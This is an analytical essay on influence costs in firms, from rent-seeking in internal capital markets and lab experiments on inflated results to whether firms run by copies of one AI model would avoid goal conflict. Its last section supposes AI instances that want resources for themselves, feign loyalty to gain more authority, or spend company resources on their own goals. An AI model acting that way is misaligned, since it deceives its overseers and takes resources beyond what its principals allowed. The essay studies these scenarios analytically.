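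Headquarters divides investment money among divisions through what economists call an internal capital market. In principle this should work well, because headquarters, unlike a bank, has the authority to move money from one project to another and so can back the best ones. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) calls this "winner-picking". Even a chief executive who mainly wants to run a big company has reason to do it, because a valuable big company is better to run than an equally big one that wastes its money. The chief executive's self-interest therefore doesn't explain why money would flow to weak divisions.

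### How a weak division gets too much

In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), Scharfstein and Stein looked for the explanation among the division managers. Their model covers two years and has a strong division and a weak one, each with its own manager, plus a chief executive and the outside investors who own the firm. Each manager enjoys running a productive division, and the chief executive enjoys being in charge of both.

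1. In the first year, each manager splits his time between running his division and making himself attractive to other employers, for example by giving needless speeches at industry conventions.
2. By the second year, each manager knows his division better than any replacement would, so the chief executive wants to keep him. If he has an outside offer, she has to make staying worth at least as much.
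3. She can do that with cash, or by giving his division a larger share of a fixed investment budget.

In an invented example, the strong division produces $200 million a year and the weak one $40 million. Each manager gets enjoyment worth 5 percent of his division's output, and the chief executive gets enjoyment worth 5 percent of their combined output. A manager who spends a day a week at conventions lowers his division's output by 5 percent that year and gets an outside offer worth $2.5 million.

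Those days cost the manager of the weak division 5 percent of $2 million in lost output, or $100,000. Staying for the second year is worth $2 million to him, so the chief executive has to add $500,000 to match the offer, which leaves the manager $400,000 ahead. The manager of the strong division would lose $500,000 in the first year and gain nothing in the second, since staying is already worth $10 million to him. Managers of weak divisions therefore seek rents more, because they have less to lose by neglecting their work and less reason to stay.

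The chief executive can pay the $500,000 in cash or move $10 million of investment from the strong division to the weak one. In this example, the investment would add $12 million to output in the strong division but only $10 million in the weak one. If it moves, the manager of the weak division gains 5 percent of the added $10 million, which is the $500,000 he needs. The manager of the strong division is less happy, but he stays because he has no better offer.

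| Form of payment | Gain to the weak division's manager | Cost to the chief executive | Cost to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Extra investment | $500,000 | $100,000 | $2 million |

Moving the investment loses $2 million in output, but the chief executive bears only 5 percent of that, or $100,000. Scharfstein and Stein assume that she could otherwise spend the owners' cash on things she values, such as travel, so paying the manager $500,000 in cash would cost her the full amount. She therefore moves the investment, which costs the owners four times as much as the cash would. Giving her $500,000 for the manager's pay wouldn't change this, because she would still move the investment and spend the cash on something else.

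That assumption about the chief executive's spending is extreme, but the argument only requires that she have some reason to save on wages. For example, she might plan to sell shares soon and want this year's profit to look high, while the damage from poor investment shows up later.

### Why it takes two layers of conflict

In this model, money is misallocated only if the division managers' interests conflict with the chief executive's and hers conflict with the owners'. If the managers' interests matched hers, she would have nobody to buy off and would put the money where it produces most, since her own enjoyment rises with output. If her interests matched the owners', she would treat their $2 million loss as her own and pay the $500,000 in cash. In that case, the weak division's manager would still waste a day a week at conventions, but the investment would go where it produces most.

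Strictly, even an owner would tilt the budget a little. At the best split, the last dollar earns the same in both divisions, so the first few dollars moved cost almost nothing. Scharfstein and Stein derive a limit on how far the tilt can go:

**return on the last dollar in the strong division ÷ return on the last dollar in the weak one ≤ 1 + (manager's share ÷ chief executive's share)**

Each person's share is the fraction of output they enjoy. If both shares are 5 percent, the chief executive may keep moving money until the last dollar would earn twice as much in the strong division as in the weak one. If she cared about output as much as an owner does, her share would be 100 percent and the limit would fall to 1.05 times as much.

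If the model is right, an AI firm whose division managers shared headquarters' goals would avoid this misallocation even if its chief executive did not fully serve the owners. A human firm that replaced only its chief executive with a loyal AI would also avoid most of it, but its division managers would keep seeking rents.

The damage also depends on which divisions share a firm, and is greatest when one is very weak and another very strong. If both are weak, the chief executive pays both managers in cash, because she gains nothing by moving money between divisions when she has to compensate the manager who loses it. If both are middling, each manager may build up outside offers only because he expects the other to do so and take some of his budget, even though everyone would be better off if neither did.

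Scharfstein and Stein argue that even if a manager in a booming industry finds outside offers more easily, this doesn't give a strong division more bargaining power, because the manager is usually too content to leave. They concede that a large enough advantage in finding offers would reverse their result.

### Paying a division to cooperate

Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, explain the same pattern by differences between divisions, without relying on any conflict between the chief executive and the owners. In their model, each division can make an investment that helps the whole firm or one that mainly helps itself. A summary of the paper, NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), uses Gucci's handbags and perfumes as an example. Both lines profit if both keep up the brand's reputation, but either could raise its own profits for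 a while by letting quality slip.

Managers are more tempted to do this when the divisions differ widely in resources or prospects. Headquarters can win their cooperation only by moving money from the division with better opportunities to the one with worse ones, and must move more as the gap widens. If the divisions are similar, it can send the money to the best opportunities.

In this model, headquarters does the best it can for the owners and makes the transfer to prevent something worse, so an outsider who banned such transfers would make the firm poorer. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, an enforceable ban would help the owners, because the chief executive would have to use cash instead.

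Rajan and his co-authors tested their predictions on diversified American firms from 1980 to 1993. They found that these firms misallocated investment, that they did so more when their divisions had more varied opportunities, and that the stock market valued such firms less. Both models predict more misallocation in firms with more varied divisions, so these results can't show which is right. A better test is whether misallocation is worse when top managers own little of the firm, which only Scharfstein and Stein's model implies.

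### What happened to 165 conglomerates

Scharfstein (1998), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, found such a link with ownership among 165 diversified American conglomerates in 1979. He measured each division's opportunities by the Tobin's Q of its industry, which is the ratio of firms' market value to the cost of replacing their assets. A high Q is a sign that investors expect new investment to pay well. In high-Q manufacturing industries, the conglomerates' divisions tended to invest less than independent firms, and in low-Q ones they tended to invest more. Economists call this evening-out of investment "corporate socialism". It was stronger in small divisions and in firms whose managers held small ownership stakes.

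By 1994, only 53 of the 165 firms, or 32 percent, were still independent, diversified conglomerates. Another 55 had sold their unrelated divisions to concentrate on one core business, and their investment came to look more like that of independent firms in the same industries. Other companies had bought most of the remaining 57, and two had gone into liquidation.

Investment changed after conglomerates refocused, which fits the idea that the conglomerate form was distorting investment. But the survival figures are weak evidence about internal politics. Corporate raiders in the 1980s were breaking up conglomerates because they believed the divisions would do better alone. They could have been wrong, or right for reasons other than rent-seeking. A takeover also doesn't show that a firm was failing.

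Judith Chevalier raised a more basic doubt in 1999, arguing that a conglomerate's divisions may differ from independent firms in ways that the data don't capture. A chemicals division that makes a mature product, for example, may have worse prospects than a young chemicals company with the same industry Q, and would be right to invest less. In reply, Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein compared the same divisions before and after their parent companies spun them off. According to Scharfstein and Stein, the divisions' investment responded markedly less to Q before the spin-offs than after. Fixed differences between divisions and independent firms can't explain that change, but parents may choose to spin off a division just when its prospects are changing.

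### Who gets the money from a windfall

Researchers who study many firms at once can't observe who has influence inside each one. *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) uses five years of internal accounts from one multinational with more than 100,000 employees. The company had 20 business units in five divisions, and 43 people ran those units over the period. The accounts recorded how much investment headquarters approved for each unit and how much the unit spent.

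Units spent less than their approved budgets nearly 85 percent of the time. Glaser and his co-authors interpret this as managers building buffers into their requests, though it could also reflect caution. Either way, the unspent budget was useful when spare cash arrived. Eight times in the five years, headquarters sold stakes in outside companies whose business was mostly unrelated to the units' work. On average, a sale brought in about two and a half times the firm's annual capital spending.

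These sales make a good test because headquarters had already approved the budgets and learned nothing new from the windfalls about which units had good projects. The researchers measured each manager's power and connections in six ways, using data on careers inside the firm, networks at work and similarity to the chief executive. Investment rose by about 40 percent on average in quarters with a windfall. More powerful managers increased investment by about 40 percent more than their peers did.

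Giving powerful managers a larger share is not necessarily a mistake, since they might also be better managers with better projects. The researchers tested this explanation and did not find that ability, or the assignment of powerful managers to promising units, accounted for the result. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), adds that powerful managers overinvested and that their units later had lower performance and productivity. These findings are much stronger evidence of waste than an uneven split alone.

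The study covers a single firm, and its findings only partly support the models. The extra money went to the best-connected managers, whereas Scharfstein and Stein expect it to go to managers of weak divisions. Some of the damage may also not be an influence cost. If a chief executive favours people who remind him of himself, without any effort on their part, that is favouritism, which Milgrom and Roberts kept separate from influence costs. A survey asked the managers about networking, but networking helps people do their jobs as well as get money.

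### What finance chiefs report

*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports a 2010 survey of chief financial officers at diversified firms in 11 western European countries. The questionnaire went to 992 firms, and 115 replied. Of those who answered the questions about division managers, 56 percent agreed that the managers try to influence how headquarters allocates capital. Only 11 percent thought that the managers would work harder if they ran independent companies, so these executives saw lobbying as a much more common problem than lack of effort.

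Lobbying affects the information that headquarters receives. About half of the executives said that forecasts from divisions turn out too optimistic, and only about a third considered them relatively reliable. A firm can rely on outside information instead. *Influence and inefficiency in the internal capital market* (Wulf, 2009) models that choice. In the model, headquarters gets private information, which division managers can distort, and public information, which they can't distort but which is imprecise. It has to weigh the cost of getting accurate reports from the managers against their value.

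The survey suggests that firms do rely less on divisional reports when they trust them less. Among firms with severe conflicts between headquarters and divisions, 89 percent gave great weight to top management's own strategic information, compared with 76 percent of the others. Firms with severe conflicts were also more likely to limit a division's investment to the cash it generated (41 percent against 18 percent). This limit has the same benefit and drawback as the universities' "tubs on their own bottoms".

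Still, about 84 percent of firms said they at least sometimes pick winners, moving money from divisions with plenty of cash to divisions with better opportunities. Some 47 percent said they at least sometimes spread money more evenly than financial criteria suggest, but only 12 percent did so often or always. Firms that regularly pick winners were more likely to also spread money evenly at times, at 52 percent against 22 percent of the rest.

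The 54 firms that spread money evenly rated several possible reasons for it.

| Reason for spreading money evenly | Share calling it very or highly important |
|---|---|
| The allocation conveys information about a division's role in the firm | 37% |
| It prevents self-serving investments within divisions (as Rajan and co-authors propose) | 20% |
| It strengthens divisions in mature industries | 20% |
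| It helps to keep division managers (as Scharfstein and Stein propose) | 13% |

The leading reason comes from a theory that Hoang and Ruckes had proposed earlier. When headquarters cuts a division's budget sharply, the division's manager learns that headquarters sees little future for it and may stop trying. Headquarters can hide its opinion by keeping budgets fairly even. This has a drawback, but it can happen without any lobbying.

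The survey gives little support to the idea that firms spread money evenly to buy off managers. Only seven firms rated keeping managers as very or highly important. Firms with severe internal conflicts spread money evenly about as often as firms with mild ones (48 and 45 percent). Managers' ownership made almost no difference either, contrary to Scharfstein's finding for 1979. But a finance chief might not admit to paying off a difficult colleague, or might describe the same decision as sending a signal. Sixteen of the 54 firms gave none of the listed reasons a high rating, so the true motive may be one no theory has covered.

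### Are diversified firms worth less because of politics?

If conglomerates waste investment, the stock market should value them less. Researchers test this by estimating what each division would be worth if it were priced like independent firms in its industry, adding up those values, and comparing the total with the conglomerate's actual market value. Rajan and his co-authors found that diversified firms were worth 9.6 percent less than this benchmark on average, a gap economists call the conglomerate discount.

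The discount on diversified firms may exist because weaker firms are the ones that diversify. Campa and Kedia (2002) and Villalonga (2004) corrected for which firms choose to diversify. Maksimovic and Phillips (2013) report in *Conglomerate Firms, Internal Capital Markets, and the Theory of the Firm* that the discount always shrank in these studies and sometimes became a premium.

An acquisition can create a discount even if combining the businesses does no harm. Suppose a firm is worth $800 million, exactly its benchmark, and buys for $150 million a business whose benchmark is $200 million. If it pays with new shares and nothing else changes, the combined firm is worth $950 million against a benchmark of $1 billion, a 5 percent discount even though no money was wasted. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf (2002) found that most of the discount that appears after acquisitions arises because the acquired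 businesses were already valued below their benchmarks.

The result also depends on the data and how firms are weighted. Villalonga found a significant premium for diversified firms when she used census records instead of companies' own reports to identify single-business firms. Hund, Monk and Tice (2012) also found a premium when they gave larger firms more weight. They argue that the usual method compares old, large conglomerates with young, small firms whose share prices reflect hopes of rapid growth.

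Maksimovic and Phillips conclude that it is strongly doubtful whether conglomerates destroy value on average. They are defending a rival theory, in which a firm diversifies because its managers are about equally good at several businesses, and this is why its divisions differ from specialist firms. But the objections come from several independent teams, and together they make the average conglomerate discount a poor measure of influence costs.

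Even a perfectly measured discount would leave out much of what matters for AI firms, because it compares diversified firms with focused ones. Employees of focused firms also lobby for promotions and budgets, and any influence costs common to both kinds of firm would cancel out.

### When outside money is scarce

A shared pool of money is most valuable when banks and investors stop lending. *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation* (Matvos and Seru, 2011) used data on American conglomerates from 1980 to 2006 to estimate the benefits and costs of sharing money among divisions. The estimated cost was that conglomerates funded the weaker division as if it were 12 percent more productive than it was, and the stronger one as if it were 9 percent less productive.

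A firm that moves its own money between divisions avoids the cost of raising funds outside, which the estimates show quadrupling in extreme financial stress. In Matvos and Seru's simulation of the 2007 and 2008 crisis, better allocation inside conglomerates offset 16 to 30 percent of the financial stress, relative to firms with no internal capital market. Finance chiefs in the European survey also see advantages in ordinary times. Seventy percent said that having several businesses in one firm considerably lowers its cost of capital, and 60 percent said that it lets the firm borrow more.

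The estimates of 12 and 9 percent are the most direct measure of how far budgets depart from productivity, but they don't identify the cause. Matvos and Seru assume a taste for equal profits among divisions and estimate how strong it must be to fit the data. Rent-seeking or a wish to hide a weak division's bad news could produce the same pattern. An AI firm would avoid the distortion only to the extent that human managers' private stakes cause it. Human conglomerates already have the benefit of a shared pool of money.

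## How much output is lost to influence activities?

Nobody has measured how much output a whole firm loses to influence activities. Firms keep no record of these activities, partly because people who inflate their results or flatter the boss try to hide it. Researchers have instead run experiments in which they control how much people can gain from influence. In laboratory experiments, groups lost between an eighth and a quarter of their output. A large field experiment in China also found harm, though it did not measure output directly.

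### A button that inflates results

Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, simulated a small workplace in a computer laboratory. In the experiment, 248 students worked in groups of one manager and three workers for five ten-minute periods. Their task was to add up tables of 36 numbers without a calculator, but they could browse the internet instead. Each correct table added 60 cents to the group's output, and each wrong one subtracted 30 cents. The manager kept 40 percent of the output. In some groups the manager decided how to divide the rest among the workers, and in others each worker got 20 percent.

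The manager could watch a screen showing how much each worker had produced. In about half the groups, workers could press a button to raise their own figure on that screen by any amount. Pressing it froze the worker's screen for 30 seconds, about half the time it takes to finish a table. The manager learned the group's true total at the end of each period, and so could tell that someone had exaggerated, but often not who.

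When managers decided the pay, 55 percent of workers used the button in a given period. Groups with the button produced $16.25 per period on average and groups without it $18.62, so the button lowered output by 12.7 percent. Removing it would raise output by 14.6 percent. (The published article gives 14.6 percent as the size of the fall, which is a slip.)

Frozen screens took up only 4.6 percent of the workers' time, which explains less than half of the loss. Hard work also paid less. An extra dollar of output raised a worker's pay by an estimated 58 cents without the button but only 39 cents with it, at least among workers who exaggerated a little. About two-thirds of the exaggerations were worth two tables or fewer, and these raised a worker's share of the pay by almost 4 percentage points, while bigger ones brought no gain. These managers seem to have corrected only for exaggerations big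 enough to notice, whereas managers in Powell's model correct perfectly for the lobbying they expect.

### What equal pay saves

Equal pay removes the financial reason to press the button, but it also removes some of the reason to work. The table shows average output per group and period.

| Who sets the workers' pay | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | $18.62 | $16.25 |
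| Nobody (equal shares) | $16.34 | $17.64 |

Groups with equal pay produced less than groups paid at the manager's discretion when people couldn't exaggerate, and more when they could. Milgrom and Roberts would expect this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. With only 15 or 16 groups in each cell, the $1.39 advantage of equal pay in the right-hand column could easily be due to chance. The equal-pay groups also produced $1.30 more with the button than without it, even though the button doesn't help people add up tables.

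If we take the averages at face value, a firm that can't remove the button should switch to equal pay. It would then produce $17.64, 5.3 percent less than the $18.62 it would produce if nobody exaggerated. The 5.3 percent figure is a better guide than 12.7 percent to what an AI firm might gain over a well-run human rival, because the rival will already have adopted the rules that protect it best.

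Corgnet and his co-authors ran another experiment with 224 students in groups of four and no manager. Each worker's share of the group's output depended on how much they appeared to have produced. With nobody watching, 93 percent of workers used the button in a given period. They spent 13.8 percent of their time looking at frozen screens, and output was 26.3 percent lower than in groups without the button. Equal pay recovered most of the lost output, again leaving output about 5 percent below what performance pay achieved when nobody could exaggerate. Students who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking exaggerated more, so firms that recruit clever people may also be recruiting people who are good at office politics.

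Some workers pressed the button even when it couldn't raise their pay. In the groups with a manager and equal pay, 36 percent did so in a given period. In an earlier version of the study, Corgnet and colleagues suggest that these workers wanted to look good in front of the manager. If so, workers still had a private stake in their status under equal pay. Curiosity is another explanation, and it fits the groups without a manager better, since about half of those who pressed the button under equal pay did so only once.

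The size of all these losses depends on the researchers' choices. If the screen had frozen for five seconds instead of 30, exaggerating would have wasted less time. Pressing the button also conveys no useful information, whereas real lobbying sometimes does. The experiments are good evidence that people will readily inflate their results when they gain from it, and that the damage goes beyond the time they spend doing so. They don't show what percentage of its output a real firm loses.

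### Hiding the evaluator

De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment with two Chinese provincial governments, reported in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*. It involved about 3,700 recent graduates on two-year contracts in rural townships. Their careers were at stake, because most wanted a permanent post afterwards and about 40 percent get one. Each had two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, but only one of them wrote the evaluation that counted. An earlier version of the paper gives examples of how an employee might please that supervisor, such as making coffee or collecting the supervisor's children from school.

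The researchers randomly chose one of each graduate's two supervisors as the evaluator. They told some graduates who it was at the start of the year and the others only at the end. They didn't tell the supervisors in either case, and asked both to rate the graduate from 1 to 7. Because the choice was random, evaluators should have been no more generous on average than the other supervisors.

The researchers' VoxDev summary, *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), reports that when the graduates knew which supervisor would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them 0.22 points higher than the other one did. When they didn't know, the difference was only 0.02 points. Colleagues also tended to pick the evaluator when asked which of the two supervisors would be more positive, even though they didn't know who the evaluator was.

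Secrecy also seems to have improved the graduates' work. Graduates who didn't know their evaluator received an average rating of 5.34 from their colleagues, compared with 5.12 for those who did. They also earned 2.4 percent more a month, because they did more of the work that brings extra pay, such as overtime and night shifts. De Janvry and his co-authors compare the overall improvement to the difference in performance between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges.

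These results are hard to convert into a share of output, because a rise of 0.22 points on a seven-point scale has no fixed value in work done, and overtime pay measures hours more than results. The loss could be larger than the experiment suggests, because a graduate who doesn't know which supervisor is the evaluator can still run errands for both. But some of the effort aimed at the evaluator was useful. The published article finds that graduates partly shifted their work towards tasks that the evaluator cared about and could see. Employees elsewhere may also have less reason to lobby, because few depend so heavily on one person's opinion.

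Hiding the evaluator's identity from employees lets an organization keep rewarding good work, unlike equal pay, and keep using what supervisors know, unlike refusing to hear from them. Human firms can therefore reduce some influence costs without giving up much, but only where an employee has more than one possible evaluator.

### Losses that take up no time

Influence can also reduce output by discouraging its victims. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, studied this in contests where the best worker wins a prize. In sessions of eight, 160 students spent half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others were paid the same way but could also win a $25 bonus for producing the most. In another version with the bonus, the students' ratings of each other's work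 helped determine their pay and who won. A postal worker also counted and graded all the envelopes as a neutral measure.

By the postal worker's measure, students produced an average of 11.1 good envelopes without a bonus and 12.3 with one. When their rivals' ratings counted toward the bonus, they produced only 9.6, which is 22 percent less than with the bonus alone and 13 percent less than with no bonus. Students also underrated their rivals, crediting them with about two fewer envelopes than the postal worker did, and in nine cases they reported that a rival had produced nothing.

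These unfair ratings came after the work was finished, so they can't have reduced output directly. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that students worked less carefully because they expected to be cheated. Among students whose rivals' ratings counted, only 60 percent expected an accurate report, and the shortfall in output disappears after controlling for this expectation. But the researchers asked about it after students had rated each other, and those who had just cheated a rival may have been more likely to say they expected the same. Whatever its cause, a record of working hours would have missed the loss, because students in every version of the experiment spent time inspecting each other's envelopes.

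A manager can also sway a decision by withholding praise. Haegele (2022) used personnel records from a large manufacturer to study talent hoarding, in which managers try to keep good workers on their team when the workers would be better off in another job at the firm. Managers gain from this because the firm judges them on their team's results. In an interview with the American Economic Association, *When managers try to keep their best workers* (2026), Haegele describes a survey of more than 3,000 of the firm's managers, in which three-quarters said that hoarding happens from time to time. She asked about managers in general to make respondents comfortable, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of them hoard.

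Haegele also compared two ratings that managers gave the same worker at the same time. One was a private rating of the past year's performance, and the other was a rating of the worker's potential, which the personnel department circulated to people filling higher posts. Some managers consistently rated potential lower than their private ratings would suggest. The gap was wider where managers had more reason to hoard workers, for example because more of their money was at stake or their team was small.

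Managers who are about to change jobs no longer have a reason to hoard talented workers. In the roughly three months before such a move, their workers' applications for other jobs in the firm rose by almost 80 percent. Those who applied only because their manager was about to move were especially likely to get the job and do well in it, so hoarding had kept strong candidates from higher positions.

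This is good evidence of bad decisions, but it doesn't measure the lost output. A worker whose manager holds her back still produces something valuable for her current team. To find the firm's loss, we would need to know how much more she would have produced in the new job and how much less her old team would have produced without her.

### Popular estimates

Newspapers and business websites often give much more definite figures. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Office politics' can cost a day per week*, 150 American executives told the staffing firm OfficeTeam that company politics wasted 19 percent of their time. Personnel Today's *Office politics costs UK companies £7.8bn a year* (2002) reported a survey in which the jobs website Reed attributed the loss of more than an hour a day in the average workplace to managers' arguments.

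These surveys mostly measure conflict, much of which has nothing to do with influence activities. OfficeTeam's executives spent most of the 19 percent mediating between other people, which is part of their job, so not all of that time was wasted.

The estimates in Pollack Peacebuilding Systems' *The Cost of Workplace Conflict* (2026) also don't separate influence activities from other conflict. Using the midpoints of ranges that managers chose in a survey, the conflict-resolution firm estimates that American managers spend 4.44 hours a week dealing with escalated conflicts. Multiplying those hours by the median manager's wage gives $157 billion a year. Using the average wage instead gives about $180 billion, and including other employees gives more than $414 billion.

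Estimates of the cost of rudeness are broader still. *Incivility's Cost to Employers* (Mayer, 2024) reports a figure of about $2 billion a day from SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, of which about $828 million is from absenteeism. By the following year the figure was $2.1 billion a day. Fortune (2025) reported that quarrels over immigration policy and other national politics had contributed to the rudeness, but such quarrels aren't attempts to influence the firm's decisions.

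Such figures can also change a great deal when they are reported. In *Productivity hampered by office politics and fruitless tasks*, Berry wrote that management consultants had put the cost of intrigue, internal politics and backstabbing to British business at £6 billion. Amble (2002) attributed £36.2 billion to office politics. Both articles apparently used the same survey, since both give 63 million days and £11 billion for badly run meetings. The larger figure seems to include meetings and other wasted time.

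Many of these organizations sell advice or services to employers, which gives them a reason to prefer large numbers. But their figures could still understate influence costs. The surveys miss the loss when a division head quietly charms the chief executive into a bad investment, because doing so causes no argument and takes little time. They also leave out what firms lose by promoting on seniority or refusing to move money between divisions.

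### A plausible range

The evidence is compatible with a typical firm losing from 1 or 2 percent to about 10 percent of its output to influence activities. This range is a rough judgement because no study measured a whole firm. The lower end is close to the 2.4 percent gain in earnings in China, which reflects only one kind of influence. The laboratory losses of 13 to 26 percent are probably too high for most firms, because the researchers made cheating easy and some groups had no way to respond. With equal pay, the loss was nearer 5 percent. Losses above 10 percent are possible where people can easily inflate their results and gain a lot by doing so.

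These findings don't give a figure for the whole economy. A product manager who needs a budget every quarter has much more to lobby for than a delivery driver whose pay depends on parcels delivered, so estimating the total loss would require knowing how many jobs are like each of these and how well their employers already limit lobbying. Adding the separate findings together wouldn't work either, because time spent lobbying, hoarded workers and misallocated investment may overlap, and the estimates of misallocated investment don't show how much of it politics caused.

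The argument for AI firms doesn't depend on the enormous popular figures. A firm with $100 million in revenue and $95 million in costs makes a profit of $5 million. If it could produce the same output for 2 percent less, its profit would rise by 38 percent, to $6.9 million. Eliminating even a loss near the bottom of the range could therefore matter in a business with thin margins, provided that doing so didn't create other costs.

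## Would a firm staffed by copies of one AI model be free of conflicting goals?

Copies of one AI model would not automatically share the same goals. They start with the same training, but a firm gives them different roles, instructions and measures of success, and any of these could bring their goals into conflict. Designers could try to prevent this by giving every copy the same objective. This ability to set a shared objective is a better argument for AI firms than the copies being identical, but shared objectives have drawbacks too.

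### Earlier versions of the idea

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Firms could copy these emulations cheaply. Shulman expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A superorganism could save a worker's mind at its most rested and alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold, but it requires copies that accept deletion. Shulman's January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to other intelligent software.

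In Shulman's account, copying does not guarantee loyalty, so a superorganism would test its copies' loyalties in staged situations and delete each copy after a limited time, before experience could change its values. Even a selfish emulation would have a reason to make its copies less selfish. If it is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, it does best if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself.

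In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) listed goal coordination among the advantages of digital minds. He argued that large human groups are inefficient because it is nearly impossible to give all their members the same purpose, and that a "copy clan" would avoid this problem. But he defined a copy clan as a group of identical or almost identical programs "sharing a common goal", so it has one by definition. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the book, made the stronger claim that digital minds could have well-aligned goals "as a result of this duplication". The case for AI firms depends on something like this stronger claim, which Bostrom's passage doesn't argue for.

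The argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) doesn't require the AIs to be copies; they could be quite different models. As Rohin Shah summarized it in the comments, a company run by AIs all aligned to one person, meaning that they reliably pursued what that person wanted, would at least avoid principal-agent costs.

Dwarkesh Patel returned to the idea of copies in the 2025 essay on automated firms, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. The copies plan every product, review every code change and conduct every negotiation. Patel concludes that every employee would work only for Google's bottom line and have the judgment to see what matters most.

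The essay is about future AI that can do basically any human job. Patel calls the essay informal and is 25 percent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. That figure covers the whole picture, including managers who merge their memories, so Patel may be more confident about the absence of internal conflict alone. The no-conflict claim covers only employees, and Patel expects a worse conflict between AI managers and shareholders.

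### What shared goals require

Suppose one copy of the model runs Google's cloud division, another runs the research lab, and headquarters asks both how to divide a batch of chips. Their goals will be free of conflict only if three conditions hold.

1. They rank the firm's options alike. Given the same facts, they agree on which division of the chips is best for the firm.
2. Neither cares specially about its own task, its own budget or its own continued running.
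3. The firm doesn't reward them separately. For example, it doesn't decide which instance to copy, retrain or shut down by looking at the results of that instance's division.

Two copies have the same parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Identical parameters don't guarantee any of the three conditions. A model's behaviour also depends on its context, and copies in different jobs have different contexts. The parameters also don't contain the firm's reward scheme.

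Two people with identical selfish characters will still compete for a promotion, because each wants it for herself. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does wrong. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. But if each twin is equally happy whichever of them gets what she wants, they behave like a single agent, and Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did.

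Copies of one AI model could still have conflicting goals if those goals are indexical, meaning that each copy wants to do something itself. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro doesn't fulfill that goal when a friend climbs it. Similarly, an AI model trained to be helpful might want users to get help from anyone, or it might want to be the one that helps. Copies with the second aim would be rivals even though they have the same character.

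Some invented numbers show how copies that follow the same rule can disagree about chips.

| Plan | Gain to the cloud division | Gain to the lab | Gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 million | $4 million | $16 million |
| B | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |

If both instances count only the firm's gain, both choose plan A. Now suppose training has made each instance count every dollar its own division gains as $1.50. The cloud instance values plan A at $22 million and plan B at $17.5 million, so it still prefers A. The lab instance values A at $18 million and B at $20 million, so it prefers B. The two instances disagree because "my own division" refers to a different division for each of them.

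Weaker favouritism might do no harm. If each instance added only 10 percent of its own division's gain, both would choose plan A, and the lab instance would switch only if it added more than about 17 percent. When a decision can take any value, as in Powell's model, even slight favouritism causes a very small amount of lobbying.

### Two instances book a flight

Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One has instructions to book the user a flight to Istanbul, and the other has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. It is hard to say whether they would cooperate. Both might be fairly satisfied if the user gets some flight, or each might try to get its own destination booked.

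Whether the instances have conflicting goals depends largely on how they treat their instructions. Suppose a user tells two instances to book a trip but gives them different destinations. If each treats its instruction as evidence of what the user wants, they can compare notes, see that the instructions differ, and agree to check with the user. They are goal-coherent because they reach the same decision once they have the same information. But if each treats its destination as the goal itself, sharing information doesn't resolve the conflict, and each has a reason to book first. A similar conflict could arise in a firm that tells one instance to raise cloud revenue and another to make research breakthroughs.

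The flights are part of a proposal for "A-corps", companies that humans would own and AIs would run. The first AI manager of an A-corp would hold a digital key to its money and contracts, and could give other instances limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. If it gave full control to an instance with different goals, that instance could spend everything on those goals. The first manager would have no legal remedy, because the law would recognise only the company, not the AIs inside it.

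The manager therefore has a strong reason to share full control only with instances it is confident share its goals. It can trust an exact copy of itself if it wants users to get help from any copy. But if it wants to be the one that helps, it can't trust even an exact copy, because that copy would want the company's resources for itself.

A copy with different instructions is harder to judge. The Istanbul instance might first let the Copenhagen instance research cars to the airport, which either trip would need, then give it more authority as trust grows. The Copenhagen instance has reason to accept because it can't achieve anything without the company's resources.

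Such a firm would need limited permissions, audits and trial periods, much as human firms do, and these take time and resources even if no instance misuses its authority. An instance that wants more authority would also have a reason to look more loyal than it is, like the candidates who collect credentials to win a promotion. Arbel and colleagues compare this arrangement to ordinary companies. They base their prediction on incentives and assume that AI agents pursue goals of their own.

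### Which human stakes would an AI agent lack?

People lobby over pay, promotion, status, job security, leisure and budgets. An AI agent doesn't need some of these, but a firm could unintentionally recreate others.

| Private stake | Does an AI agent have it? | What could create or strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No | Letting instances spend company resources on their own goals |
| Leisure | No, unless it imitates a human brain | Copying a human mind that gets tired or bored |
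| Promotion | Not by default | Copying the instances with the best results |
| Budget | Not by default | Giving more computing power to successful divisions |
| Status | Uncertain | Training that rewards approval |
| Job security | Uncertain | Shutting down instances whose results are poor |

An instance draws no salary and can't leave for a rival, so it couldn't use an outside offer to get a bigger budget, as the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model do. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that an A-corp could hire AIs with different goals by letting them spend some of its resources as they like. Those resources would work as a wage, and the AIs could lobby for a higher one.

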